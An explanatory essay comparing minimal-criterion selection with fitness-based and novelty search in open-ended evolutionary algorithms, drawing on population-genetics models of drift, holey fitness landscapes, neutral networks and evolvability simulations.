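# Minimal Criteria and Fitness-Based Search in Open-Ended Learning, and Whether Undirected Drift Yields More Diverse Agents

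## What it means to accept candidates instead of ranking them

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search method that imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate designs, such as robot controllers, circuits or game levels, and repeatedly copies some of them with small random changes. Most such algorithms score every candidate and give the high scorers more offspring. A minimal-criterion system only checks whether each candidate meets a fixed condition, and all those that do may reproduce on equal terms.

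The idea belongs to research on open-ended learning and open-ended evolution, which seeks a process that keeps producing new and non-trivial forms, as life on Earth seems to have done for billions of years. Advocates of minimal criteria expect a population without ranking to produce more varied and surprising designs than one selected for reward. Whether it does depends on what counts as variety and on details of the selection rule that are easy to confuse.

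### The loop, and two ways of choosing parents

According to *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018), every evolutionary system has to turn a genetic description into behaviour, evaluate that behaviour to decide which individuals reproduce, and reproduce those individuals with variation. On a computer, this is roughly a loop in which the program builds and tests a candidate from each genome in the population, selects parents, and copies each parent with random mutations. Because the population has a limited size, the offspring replace some existing members before the loop repeats.

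One of the earliest ways of selecting parents is fitness-proportionate selection, which *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) credits to John Holland. If candidate $i$ has score $f_i$ in a population of $N$, its chance of being the next parent is

$$p_i = \frac{f_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}.$$

Now take a minimal criterion with threshold $\tau$, and let $M$ be the number of candidates that pass. The chance becomes

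$$p_i = \begin{cases} 1/M & \text{if } f_i \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The criterion can use a different score from the ranking, or it can be a yes-or-no test with no score, such as "stays inside the maze". Using one score for both rules makes them easy to compare. Suppose five candidates score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10.

| Candidate | Score | Fitness-based | $\tau = 0$ | $\tau = 2$ | $\tau = 4$ | $\tau = 10$ |
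|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 10% | 20% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 15% | 20% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 20% | 20% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| E | 10 | 50% | 20% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

With the threshold at 0, every candidate passes, so the criterion has no effect. At 2, candidate E no longer has any advantage over B. At 10, E is the only parent, so the criterion is stricter than the fitness rule. Above 10, there are no parents and the process halts. For this reason, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, add a corollary to their condition that reproduction needs a non-trivial minimal criterion: the seed individual that starts evolution must already meet it.

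Selection can be about as strong without ranking as with it. A standard way to measure this is the effective number of parents, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared selection probabilities. This is about 3.1 for the fitness rule above, and a threshold of 3 leaves exactly three parents. But only the fitness rule rewards further improvement. If E's score rises from 10 to 20, its share goes from 50% to 67% under the fitness rule and stays the same under the criterion.

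Adding a constant to every score also changes the chances of selection under the fitness rule. *Using Artificial Intelligence Models in System Identification* (2013) gives the example of two candidates that score 1 and 2, whose chances are one third and two thirds. If both scores rise by 10, the chances become 48% and 52%, although the gap between the scores is unchanged. A threshold that also rises by 10 selects the same parents as before.

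Some methods, such as truncation selection, resemble a minimal criterion but still rank candidates. *Equivalence of Probabilistic Tournament and Polynomial Ranking Selection* (2008) defines truncation selection as giving the $k$ fittest individuals equal chances and the rest none, so whether an individual is admitted depends on how fit the others are. If all five candidates improved tenfold, truncation with $k = 2$ would still admit only D and E, whereas a fixed threshold of 4 would now admit everyone. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, make the related point that a criterion can be very strict even while many individuals satisfy it. Strictness is how hard the test is, and the pass rate also depends on how good the population has become.

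Ranking can also return when a system chooses which members to remove. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) describes a scheme that repeatedly draws a small group and deletes its worst member. Fitter individuals have more offspring only because they live longer. A system with no single fitness score can still prefer some members to others. *Genesis* (2026) presents a platform for evolution "without fitness functions", in which agents must satisfy fixed physical constraints. The program then picks survivors by Pareto dominance, under which one agent beats another if it does at least as well on every measure, such as energy efficiency or resource acquisition, and better on at least one.

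### Why anyone would drop the ranking

Repeatedly favouring the top scorers makes a population more alike. In the example, E's descendants are expected to make up half of the next generation and, ignoring mutation, about 77% of the one after. If E is a mediocre solution with nothing better nearby, the search has by then lost most of its alternatives.

Maesani, Fernando and Floreano (2014), in *Artificial Evolution by Viability Rather than Competition*, tested this complaint by comparing an algorithm that lets every candidate within certain bounds survive and reproduce with an otherwise similar one that ranks candidates. On ten single-objective test problems, the accepting algorithm kept higher genetic diversity for nearly the whole run, and on nine of them it ended with more distinct solutions, though its search took longer. This supports acceptance alone less strongly than it seems to, because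 the algorithm also tracks families descended from the same ancestor and favours small families when choosing parents, which actively spreads the population. When Maesani and colleagues removed that mechanism, the accepting algorithm found more distinct solutions than the ranking one on only four problems and did about equally well on the others.

The more ambitious argument is that a score can be deceptive, meaning that following it leads to a dead end. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when one pulls one's fingers apart, the most direct way to try to escape. Getting out requires first pushing the fingers together, which is a step backwards on any natural measure of progress. Another example is a two-legged robot that cannot yet walk. A score for distance travelled favours robots that fall the farthest,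 and falling far is probably a poor starting point for walking.

Such intermediate designs are called stepping stones. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes them as waypoints that are not known ahead of time and may not increasingly resemble the final solution. The argument against ranking is that a score measures resemblance to the goal, or something close to it, so selecting on the score removes designs that resemble the goal less, even when some routes to the goal pass through them. The more ambitious the goal, the less likely it is that anyone can write down a score that avoids this problem.

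Lehman and Stanley define a deceptive problem as one on which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. That makes it almost true by definition that pursuing the objective fails on deceptive problems, so the open question is how common such problems are. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that some researchers think deception is overrated, while others hold that every challenging problem contains some of it. Many remedies keep the objective, such as making similar candidates share their fitness or training on a graded series of tasks. Lehman and Stanley reply that these treat only the symptoms, because the score still rewards moving in the wrong direction. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) argues instead that objectives can solve deceptive problems without explicit diversity maintenance.

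Even if the argument holds, a minimal criterion protects only the stepping stones that pass it. Suppose B, with its score of 2, is the only candidate in the table whose descendants could become something remarkable. The fitness rule gives B a 10% chance of being the next parent. A threshold of 2 raises this to 25%, and a threshold of 3 cuts it to zero. Soros and colleagues argue that if reproduction on Earth had required anything a single cell couldn't do, evolution would have discarded its own building blocks.

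Part of the appeal comes from biology. *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (2023) notes that in nature, an organism counts as fit because its traits let it survive and reproduce. Evolutionary computation reverses this by letting a candidate reproduce because it has traits that the designer asked for. Thomas Ray, who built the artificial world Tierra, objected that "such artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection." *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017), which quotes Ray, adds that letting organisms copy themselves is not enough either, because the world must also allow new kinds of interaction to evolve.

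Some biologists doubt that selection drives complexity at all. Stephen Jay Gould argued that the upper limit of complexity rises because lineages drift at random but cannot fall below the least complexity a cell needs to reproduce. This process is very nearly drift under a minimal criterion. Lehman and Stanley are sympathetic to the broader doubt about selection's role, which they call growing yet controversial.

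### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's own answer to deception was novelty search, which throws out the objective and rewards candidates for behaving differently from current and past ones. The designer first picks a few features that describe behaviour, such as the spot where a robot ends up. These features span the behaviour space. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is the sparseness of its surroundings in that space, measured as the mean distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$:

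$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

The neighbours come from the present population and from a permanent archive. A candidate enters the archive if its novelty $\rho$ exceeds a threshold $\rho_{min}$ when it appears. Suppose behaviour is a position on a line, earlier robots have stopped at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and $k = 2$. A robot that stops at 1.5 is 0.5 units from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.5. A robot that stops at 6 is 4 units from both 2 and 10, so its novelty is 4. Once several robots have stopped near 6, novelty there falls and selection favours other positions.

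Novelty search is feasible because a huge number of different genomes produce the same behaviour, which limits how many behaviours there are to try. For example, all the controllers that leave a robot at a given spot count as one behaviour. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did better than searching for the objective in mazes with misleading dead ends and in a walking task.

Those results don't count in favour of drift, because novelty search ranks its candidates as firmly as fitness-based search does, though on a different scale that shifts as the archive fills. Lehman and Stanley say that it is not a random walk, since the archive discourages the search from returning to what it has already explored. Stanley and colleagues also distinguish it from random search because it needs real information about how each candidate differs from earlier ones, which a population drifting under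 a criterion does not use.

### Five selection rules

Much of the disagreement about minimal criteria comes from treating unlike rules as one. The table sets out five.

| Rule | Who may reproduce | Chances among them | Active spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based search | all with a positive score | higher for higher scores | none |
| Drift with no criterion | all | equal | none |
| Drift under a criterion | those that pass | equal | none |
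| Criterion plus novelty reward | those that pass | higher for rarer behaviour | crowding lowers the reward |
| Criterion plus limited niches | those that pass and find room | equal within a niche | surplus in a full niche dies |

Actual systems depart slightly from these definitions. Some choose parents at random from the candidates that pass, while the artificial world of Soros and colleagues puts those candidates in a queue so that each gets a turn. Neither method favors one passing candidate over another.

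Minimal criteria were first used in combination with novelty search. Soros and colleagues recount that novelty search worked well for robots in an enclosed maze but poorly when the robots could leave, because there are endless new ways to wander outside. In 2010 Lehman and Stanley therefore added a minimal criterion, such as staying inside the maze, and rewarded novelty only among candidates that met it. The novelty reward still drove the exploration, with the criterion excluding useless candidates.

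Limited niches spread a population without any measure of novelty. A niche is a region of behaviour, or a resource, that supports a limited number of individuals. *Evolvability Is Inevitable* (Lehman and Stanley, 2013) describes one model in which every organism leaves two offspring, each niche has a maximum size, and chance alone decides which organisms survive within a niche. If all the offspring in a full niche stay there, half must die, so a parent can expect one surviving child. A mutant that lands in an empty niche keeps both of its children, and after three generations it may have eight descendants, while a lineage that stays in the full niche can expect one. This favours lineages that move, even though no organism outcompetes another. The model's only criterion is finding room, and adding a pass-or-fail test gives the last rule in the table.

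### Three kinds of diversity

"More diverse" can mean at least three things. Diversity within a run is how much the members of one population differ from each other at one moment. Diversity between runs is how far apart the populations of independent runs end up. Coverage over time is how much of the behaviour space a run has visited since it began.

Diversity within a population and diversity across runs can rank two methods in opposite orders. For example, a behaviour space might have ten cells in a row, and each population might have four members. Under a spreading method, every run places its members in cells 1, 4, 7 and 10 and keeps them there. Under a wandering method, all four members start in cell 5 and move together from cell to cell, so one run may wander to cell 1 and another to cell 10.

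| | Spreading method | Wandering method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance between members of one run | 5 cells | 0 |
| Distance between the centres of the two runs | 0 | 9 cells |
| Cells visited per run | 4 | 5 and 6 |

The spreading method is the better choice for getting a varied set of designs from a single run, but wandering may work better for someone who runs the program many times hoping for a surprise. An experimenter can therefore make either method look better by reporting only the variety within a run or only the surprises across many runs.

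Data from Soros and colleagues show a similar pattern. When they loosened a strict criterion to a moderate one, the number of separate clusters of body colours in the population at a given moment rose from 1.34 to 2.24, while the number of colour categories visited over a whole run rose from 51 to 178.5 out of 216.

None of the measures distinguishes a good design from a pointless one. Stanley and colleagues remark that a search can keep producing new but jittery, senseless robot movements almost forever. A high diversity score would therefore fulfil only part of what advocates of minimal criteria have promised.

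### The claim that populations should drift

*Watts* (Dharna, Summers and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a software framework for building and comparing open-ended learning algorithms, suggests that open-ended systems might require the training distribution to "drift through parameter space without a target to optimize towards". Any candidate that meets a minimum threshold of quality enters the population. The paper does not promise that this would produce more variety than a reward would. Soros and colleagues state that expectation more explicitly, arguing that a minimal criterion lets through innovations of no discernible benefit to the individual, which selection for performance would have discarded.

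Dharna and colleagues also call the criterion task-agnostic, and give as an example a test of how similar an agent is to its neighbour. The criterion they write out for the POET algorithm is of another sort. POET evolves training levels for agents, and a mutated level $E_{child}$ enters the population if

$$MC_{min} \le R(\theta_{parent}, E_{child}) \le MC_{max}.$$

Here $\theta_{parent}$ is the agent paired with the parent level, and $R$ is the reward that this agent earns on the new level. The lower bound excludes levels that are too hard, and the upper bound excludes levels that are too easy. Since $R$ is the task reward, the criterion depends entirely on the task. It is agnostic only in that all levels within the bounds count equally.

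The criterion can be tied even more closely to the task. Maesani and colleagues start with bounds wide enough to include the whole initial population, then narrow them step by step towards the values that the user wants. The method doesn't rank candidates at any step, but over the whole run the moving bounds drive the population towards a target, much as raising $\tau$ from 0 to 10 in the five-candidate example eventually leaves only E. Movement above a threshold can be called drift only if the threshold stays fixed, or at least doesn't move towards the goal.

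In POET, the levels drift under a criterion but the agents do not. The program picks parent levels at random and removes the oldest ones. The agents learn each level by ordinary optimisation for reward, and the program regularly copies the best-scoring agent for a level into that level's slot.

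## What population genetics predicts about drift and diversity

Population genetics is the mathematical study of how the make-up of a population changes from one generation to the next. Its basic models predict that when parents are chosen at random, a population stays fairly uniform at any one moment, while separate populations become increasingly different from each other. Philosophers and biologists still disagree about what drift is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*. That disagreement doesn't affect these models, which require only random parents and random mutations.

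### Variance within a run and between runs

Suppose each of $N$ asexual individuals has one numerical trait, such as the length of a robot's leg. For each of the $N$ children in the next generation, the program picks a parent at random, copies the parent's trait and adds a random mutation with mean 0 and variance $V_m$. Biologists call this the Wright-Fisher model.

Let $V(t)$ be the expected variance of the trait within the population in generation $t$. It equals half the average squared difference between two members, so we can find it by following pairs. Two children have the same parent with probability $1/N$, in which case only their own mutations separate them. Otherwise they also inherit the difference between their two parents. Either way, the new mutations add $V_m$ to the variance. This gives

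$$V(t+1) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)V(t) + V_m.$$

The random choice of parents removes a fraction $1/N$ of the variance $V$ each generation, while mutation adds a constant amount $V_m$. The loss and gain balance when $V/N = V_m$, so the variance within a run levels off at $N V_m$.

Members of two independent runs never have a parent in common, so if both runs start from the same individual, nothing removes the differences that build up between them. The variance between runs then grows by about $V_m$ per generation. The figures below use $V_m = 0.01$.

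| Generation | Within a run, $N = 100$ | Within a run, $N = 1{,}000$ | Between runs, either size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

After 10,000 generations, the members of a population of 100 typically lie about 1 unit from their own run's average, while the runs' averages lie about 10 units from the common starting point. These distances arise without selection, so they can also serve as a baseline for judging whether selection is acting in an artificial world.

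The growth between runs does not depend on population size. Gavrilets gives the same result in *A dynamical theory of speciation on holey adaptive landscapes* for genetic distance, the number of genes at which two individuals differ. A population of $N$ produces $N$ times as many mutations as a single lineage, but each has a one in $N$ chance of eventually spreading to everyone, so the two factors cancel.

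Ten separate runs of 100 individuals therefore produce far more variety than one run of 1,000. After 10,000 generations, the ten runs pooled have a variance of about 90, against 10 for the single run. The runs have to be completely separate, though. In Gavrilets's equations for a population split into islands, even rare migration eventually stops the islands from diverging, although they end up further apart when migration is rarer. Variety within each island rises to the level of a single population of the combined size.

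The figures also assume that the trait can take any value. With a finite number $L$ of two-state genes, two unrelated genomes differ at about half of them, so the genetic distance between runs levels off at $L/2$. A minimal criterion can set a tighter limit. If only trait values in a range 20 units wide pass, the variance between runs levels off at about 33, when the runs have spread evenly over the range.

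A criterion can also reduce the variance within a run without excluding any value of the trait. Suppose that only $M$ of the $N$ candidates pass in each generation, for reasons unrelated to leg length. Two children now share a parent with probability $1/M$, so the variance in leg length levels off at $M V_m$. If 10 candidates out of 100 pass, the variance levels off at 0.1 instead of 1. The variance between runs still grows by $V_m$ per generation. Making a criterion stricter may therefore greatly reduce the variety within a single population without reducing the variety across runs.

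### Common ancestry and clustering

The variance within a run levels off because its members are close relatives. If we trace the ancestry of two members backwards, their lines have a $1/N$ chance of meeting in each generation, so they meet after $N$ generations on average. In a population of 100, two members have had about 100 generations to collect different mutations, and 100 times 0.01 gives the variance of 1. The whole population descends from one individual about $2N$ generations earlier, so everyone in generation 10,000 descends from a single member of roughly generation 9,800. All the other lineages of that time have died out, although no individual was better than another.

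Some traits come in distinct types instead of on a scale. The infinite-alleles model assumes that every mutation creates a type that has never existed before. Let $u$ be the probability that a child mutates and $F$ the probability that two members have the same type. Two children match only if neither has mutated and their parents were either the same individual or two individuals of the same type:

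$$F = (1-u)^2\left[\frac{1}{N} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)F\right], \qquad \text{so} \qquad F \approx \frac{1}{1+2Nu}.$$

With $N = 100$ and $u = 0.01$, $F$ is about 1/3, so two random members differ in type about two thirds of the time. The Ewens sampling formula gives about 8 types among the 100 individuals. Three equally common types would produce the same diversity of 2/3, so most of the 8 must be rare.

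Common ancestry also makes a drifting population clump in space. Young, Roberts and Stuhne (2001), in *Reproductive pair correlations and the clustering of organisms*, simulated 20,000 "Brownian bugs", starting at random points in a square. In each cycle, every bug had an even chance of dying or splitting in two. The offspring appeared on top of its parent, and then each bug took a small random step. Nothing attracted the bugs to one another or to any particular place, yet after 100 cycles they had formed patches, because bugs could die anywhere but new ones could appear only where a parent was.

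The usual equation for the density of such a population does not predict the patches. Because births and deaths balance, they cancel out of the equation, which predicts that an even spread will stay even. Young and colleagues call this the "correct (but useless)" answer. It is correct as an average over many runs, since the patches form in different places each time, but it does not describe any single run. Stirring the simulated fluid drew the patches out into long filaments but did not eliminate them.

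The same thing should happen in a behaviour space if children usually behave much like their parents. A drifting population would then occupy a few clumps, in positions that depend on chance. *Spatial clustering of interacting bugs* (2010) describes a version with competition, in which a bug's chances of dying and reproducing depend on how many others are nearby. Clusters still form, but at regular intervals that depend on the range over which the bugs compete. The population will spread out only if something penalises crowding.

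### How selection for a score compares

Selection for a score usually makes a single population more uniform than drift does. Suppose a mutant with twice as many offspring as anyone else appears in a population of 100. If its line survives the first few generations, the ratio of its descendants to everyone else doubles each generation, going from 1:99 to 99:1 in about 13 generations. Biologists call this a selective sweep. Almost all members now share an ancestor from about 13 generations ago, so even a trait that has no effect on the score has a variance of only about 0.13, compared with 1 under drift. The variance recovers over the next few hundred generations unless another sweep comes first.

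How selection affects the differences between runs depends on the fitness landscape, an imaginary surface over the space of designs, where height represents the score. If the landscape has one peak, at a trait value of 50, every run under selection climbs to about 50 and stays there, while drifting runs continue to spread. Runs converge this way only in traits that affect the score. Every surviving lineage continues to collect mutations in its other traits, because selection neither helps nor hinders them, so runs under selection move apart in those traits as fast as drifting runs do.

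When there are several peaks, selection can make runs diverge faster than drift does. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* notes that populations under selection may become trapped on suboptimal peaks, and chance events early in a run can determine which peak it climbs. If half the runs end up at −50 and the other half at 50, the variance between them is 2,500. Drift at 0.01 per generation would take 250,000 generations to match that. A deceptive score with many dead ends may therefore produce more variety across runs than no score at all, though many of the resulting designs may be mediocre.

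Selection can also preserve variety within a run when it favors rare types. In a drifting population of 100 with two equally common types and no mutation, one type disappears after about 140 generations on average. If the rarer type always leaves more offspring, its numbers recover whenever they fall, and both types can last far longer. Novelty search and limited niches both give rare types this advantage. Drift under a minimal criterion does not, so these models give no reason to expect such drift to spread a population out.

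### Drift among viable designs

The holey landscape is biology's version of a minimal criterion. Every genotype is either viable (fitness 1) or inviable (fitness 0), and the inviable genotypes are the holes.

To explain how new species arise, Gavrilets prefers this picture to the geneticist Sewall Wright's older one of peaks and valleys. On Wright's landscape, a population on one peak can reach another only by crossing a valley, and selection opposes every step down. Gavrilets argues that the valleys may be an artifact of drawing landscapes in three dimensions. Real organisms vary in a huge number of ways, and in a space with that many dimensions, well-adapted genotypes form connected clusters that extend across the whole space. A population can drift along a cluster without becoming less fit, and two populations become separate species when they reach opposite sides of a hole.

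Gavrilets's own model applies the pass-or-fail test to pairs of individuals, which can have viable offspring only if they differ at no more than $K$ genes. A minimal criterion in an evolutionary algorithm usually tests candidates one at a time. This is closer to the simpler landscape in *Evolutionary accessibility of mutational pathways* (2011), where each genotype is viable with probability $p$, independently of the others. That makes the landscape a case of percolation, which physicists also use to describe how water seeps through porous rock.

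*Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* explains that above a threshold value of $p$, a single network of viable genotypes extends across the whole space. Below it, the viable genotypes form separate islands. For $L$ two-state genes, the threshold is roughly $1/L$, where a viable genotype has on average one viable neighbour. With 1,000 genes, a criterion that rejected 99.8% of genomes could still leave most viable ones connected. Real criteria don't accept genomes at random, so this figure only illustrates that a strict criterion need not confine a population to a small area.

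Even where a route exists, a population may take a long time to find it. Yubero, Manrubia and Aguirre (2017), in *The space of genotypes is a network of networks*, modelled populations in a changing environment where many genotypes were inviable. When enough genotypes were inviable, populations got stuck in local networks of genotypes for a time, then jumped suddenly to a neighbouring network through a narrow link. Populations that stayed stuck could die out.

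Østman objects in *Holey Fitness Landscapes* that all-or-nothing fitness approximates nature poorly, because populations can cross fitness valleys that are not completely lethal. This objection applies more to the biological model than to the algorithms, where a candidate that fails the criterion leaves no offspring. But it also means that a minimal criterion can block routes that natural selection would leave open, since a slightly unfit organism may still have a few descendants.

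The broadest evidence that life evolves on holey landscapes comes from *Drift on holey landscapes as a dominant evolutionary process* (Dochtermann, Klock and colleagues, 2021; published in PNAS in 2023). The study covers traits that vary along a scale, including many behaviours and physiological processes. Selection for certain combinations of traits should affect how those traits vary together genetically. Dochtermann and colleagues compared genetic variation in 60 species of animals and plants, from six phyla, with variation in populations simulated on different kinds of landscape. The real data resembled the data from holey landscapes with many dimensions and did not fit the standard models of selection.

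The argument is indirect, because nobody can observe the whole landscape a species evolved on. Dochtermann and colleagues accept that landscapes they did not simulate might produce the same pattern. A rugged landscape with many dimensions might turn into a holey one, as its peaks average out and its valleys become holes.

No published reply seems to have challenged the analysis directly, but other findings suggest caution. *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* attributes the shape of genetic variation to selection on a single trait, size. New mutations in flies change wings mostly along one axis, dominated by size, but the genetic variation within populations is more even across axes, as expected if selection keeps removing variation in size. *Deep mutational scans clarify the record of evolution* (2025) discusses simulations and yeast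 experiments that reconcile frequent beneficial mutations with long-term patterns that look neutral. A pattern that resembles drift is therefore weak evidence against selection. Even if Dochtermann and colleagues are right about the landscape, their study of how traits vary together doesn't show whether drift produces more variety than selection would.

### Hidden selection for robustness

A population on a holey landscape does not drift quite at random, even though all its viable members have equal chances of reproducing. Two parents that pass the criterion can expect the same number of children, but if one is surrounded by viable genotypes and the other is at the edge of a hole, more of the first parent's children will pass, so it can expect more grandchildren.

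Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999), in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, worked out how strong this effect is. Their model is a neutral network, a set of equally fit genotypes with links between those that differ by a single mutation. Let $P_s$ be the share of the population that has genotype $s$, $\mu$ the chance that a child mutates, and $K$ the number of mutations it could undergo. Once the shares in a very large population have settled down, they satisfy

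$$P_s = R\left[(1-\mu)P_s + \frac{\mu}{K}\sum_{t \sim s} P_t\right],$$

where the sum covers all viable neighbours $t$ of $s$. The first term in the brackets counts children that have not mutated, and the second counts mutants that arrive from neighbouring genotypes. Some children land in holes, so the factor $R$ scales the shares up until they add to 1 again.

Now let $d_s$ be the number of viable neighbours of $s$, and $\langle d \rangle$ the average of this number over the members of the population. Adding up the equation for all genotypes gives $R = 1/(1-\mu+\mu\langle d \rangle/K)$. When we put this back in, both the mutation rate and $K$ cancel, leaving

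$$\langle d \rangle P_s = \sum_{t \sim s} P_t.$$

The shares therefore form an eigenvector of the network's adjacency matrix, a grid with a 1 for each linked pair of genotypes and a 0 for every other pair. The population's average number of viable neighbours, which van Nimwegen and colleagues call its neutrality, equals the matrix's largest eigenvalue, or spectral radius. On a connected network, neutrality is higher than the plain average over genotypes whenever some genotypes have more viable neighbours than others.

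A simple example is a star-shaped network in which one central genotype has four viable neighbours, each of whose only viable neighbour is the centre.

| | Viable neighbours | Share if spread evenly | Share in a large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Each outer genotype | 1 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Average viable neighbours | | 1.6 | 2 |

The spectral radius of this network is 2. If each genotype has ten possible mutants, then 16% of mutants are viable when the population is evenly spread and 20% once it has settled. A pass-or-fail rule therefore still selects among the candidates that pass, favouring robust designs, whose mutants tend to remain viable.

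Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory on simulated RNA molecules 18 letters long. Molecules that folded into a target shape copied themselves about once per unit of time, and all others about once per 10,000 units, which is nearly a minimal criterion. The network of viable sequences contained 51,028 sequences, with an average of 12.0 viable neighbours each and a spectral radius of 15.7. Populations of 10,000 molecules converged to an average of 15.7 viable neighbours, whether they started from a sequence with 24 or one with 5. This average is 31% higher than it would be if the population were spread evenly over the network.

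The effect depends on population size multiplied by mutation rate. If this product is well below 1, the population nearly always consists of a single genotype and moves over the network as a single random walker, without favouring the robust parts. In the RNA simulations, the full effect appeared when the product was above about 500. The earlier example, with 100 individuals and a mutation rate of 0.01, has a product of 1 and would show little of the effect. But if an evolutionary algorithm mutates every child, the product equals the population size, so a population of several hundred could evolve considerable robustness.

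How a program handles failed children also matters. Van Nimwegen and colleagues compare two random walkers on the network. The first picks any mutation and stays where it is if the result is not viable. It spends equal time at every viable genotype, which in the star gives an average of 1.6 viable neighbours. The second always moves to a viable neighbour. In the star, it spends half its time at the centre, for an average of 2.5. A program that follows a single lineage and retries failed mutations until one passes behaves like the second walker, so retrying can bias the search towards robust designs.

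Research on proteins fits the theory. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) also points out that standard neutral theory cannot predict this rise in robustness, because it usually assumes that robustness stays constant. Small populations can evolve a different kind of robustness. In *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, small populations of self-copying computer programs settled on fitness peaks with few slightly harmful mutations, while large populations settled on peaks with many. Under a pure pass-or-fail minimal criterion, no mutation is slightly harmful, so this second kind of robustness should not evolve.

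At high mutation rates, selection for robustness to mutation can outweigh a large advantage in reproduction. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) evolved 40 pairs of populations of self-copying programs, with a mutation rate four times as high in one member of each pair. In 12 pairs, the program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the two competed, the faster program won at low mutation rates. At high enough rates, the slower program won in all 12 pairs, because more of its mutants still worked well.

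This selection can also stop a large population from exploring. Smerlak (2021), in *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk*, revisited a word game by the biologist John Maynard Smith in which every meaningful four-letter word is viable and a mutation changes one letter. WORD can become GENE by way of WORE, GORE and GONE. The game has 2,268 words in one connected network, so drift could in principle reach any of them from any other. But once a large population has settled, 420 of the words make up 90% of it. A word's frequency depends on the wider network around it as well as on its number of viable neighbours. SAYS and SEED each have 21 viable neighbours, but SAYS is 10,000 times as frequent.

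Smerlak then ran simulations of up to 10,000 generations with a 10% chance of mutation. Populations of 1,000 nearly always evolved GENE from WORD. They rarely evolved ARTS from OPUS, which lies on a narrow ridge of words away from the well-connected core. A population of 100 was more likely to succeed than one of 1,000, because the larger population had to find ARTS within the first few generations, before it became trapped in the core.

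In an open space with no holes, a larger population has more variance at any moment, but on an irregular network it can visit less than a smaller one, contrary to what advocates of minimal criteria might expect. The problem gets worse with longer words. Seven-letter words have a connected network of 2,081, but a settled population has only as much variety as one spread evenly over about 43 of them.

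Sexual reproduction can strengthen the effect. Kalirad, Burch and Azevedo (2024) found in *Genetic drift promotes and recombination hinders speciation on holey fitness landscapes* that mixing two parents' genes selects for robustness in large, varied populations, which makes separate populations become incompatible more slowly. So the rule that runs diverge at the same speed whatever their population size can fail once a criterion applies.

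Robust designs need not behave alike. In the RNA experiment only one shape passes, so all viable mutants share it, however different their sequences. Under a criterion such as staying inside a maze, a robot's viable children can go to quite different places. But a lineage can also become robust because its mutations hardly change its behaviour, and its genomes may then continue to diverge with little change in what the robots do.

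*Phenotypic stasis with genetic divergence* reports a similar pattern in real nematodes. Replicate populations kept much the same way of moving over 100 generations in the laboratory, while the genetic variation underlying it diverged between them, largely through drift. The mathematics of neutral networks counts only how many of a parent's children pass, so Lehman and Stanley used simulations to find out how varied those children are.

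## Simulations of evolution without competition

In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley asked whether organisms can become more evolvable when nothing favours the better-adapted ones. Evolvability here means the variety in form or behaviour among an individual's mutated offspring. If it rises by itself, a population whose members aren't ranked should get better at exploring over time.

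Lehman and Stanley ran five simulations, two of drift with no criterion and three with limited niches. None includes fitness-based search, so they can show whether evolvability rises without such search but not whether it would have risen more with it.

### How drift separates lineages

In the simplest model, an organism has only two inherited traits. One is its position on a grid, where each square is a niche. The other is its evolvability, the chance that it moves to a neighbouring square in a given generation. Every organism starts on the central square with an evolvability of 0.05, which has a 1% chance in each generation of changing by up to 0.005 in either direction. Lehman and Stanley let 40,000 organisms drift for 3,000 generations and repeated the run 50 times.

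Evolvability averaged over all organisms did not change significantly, as one would expect when increases and decreases are equally likely. But it rose when Lehman and Stanley averaged within each niche first and then across niches. To see how the two averages can differ, suppose 90 organisms with an evolvability of 0.04 share one niche, while 10 organisms with 0.06 have a niche each. The average over organisms is 0.042, and the average over niches is 0.058.

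The more evolvable organisms end up alone because they travel faster. A lineage with evolvability $e$ makes about $et$ moves in $t$ generations, and because the moves go in random directions, it ends up roughly $\sqrt{et}$ squares from the start. Over 3,000 generations, a lineage travels about 12 squares from the start if its evolvability is 0.05 and about 17 if it is 0.10. The least evolvable lineages stay crowded near the centre. Lehman and Stanley compare the process to a centrifuge and report a correlation of 0.735 between evolvability and distance from the centre at the end of the runs.

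Drift has sorted the population by evolvability without raising the average, because organisms on the outskirts leave no more descendants than those in the middle. The highest evolvability in a large population may rise by chance. A biologist who collected one specimen from every niche might still conclude that evolvability had increased overall, and might credit natural selection.

The runs are also short, at 3,000 generations. In a drifting population of 40,000, the most recent common ancestor of two members lived about 40,000 generations earlier on average, so the variance within a run has reached only about 7% of its eventual level. Slow lineages in the centre and fast ones at the rim are therefore an early pattern, seen while the population is still spreading from a single point. Much later, the population would be a cluster of relatives that drifts as a group, and their distance from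 the starting square would mostly reflect where their shared ancestor had been. The more evolvable members should still tend to lie near the edge of the cluster, but the gap between the two averages should stop growing.

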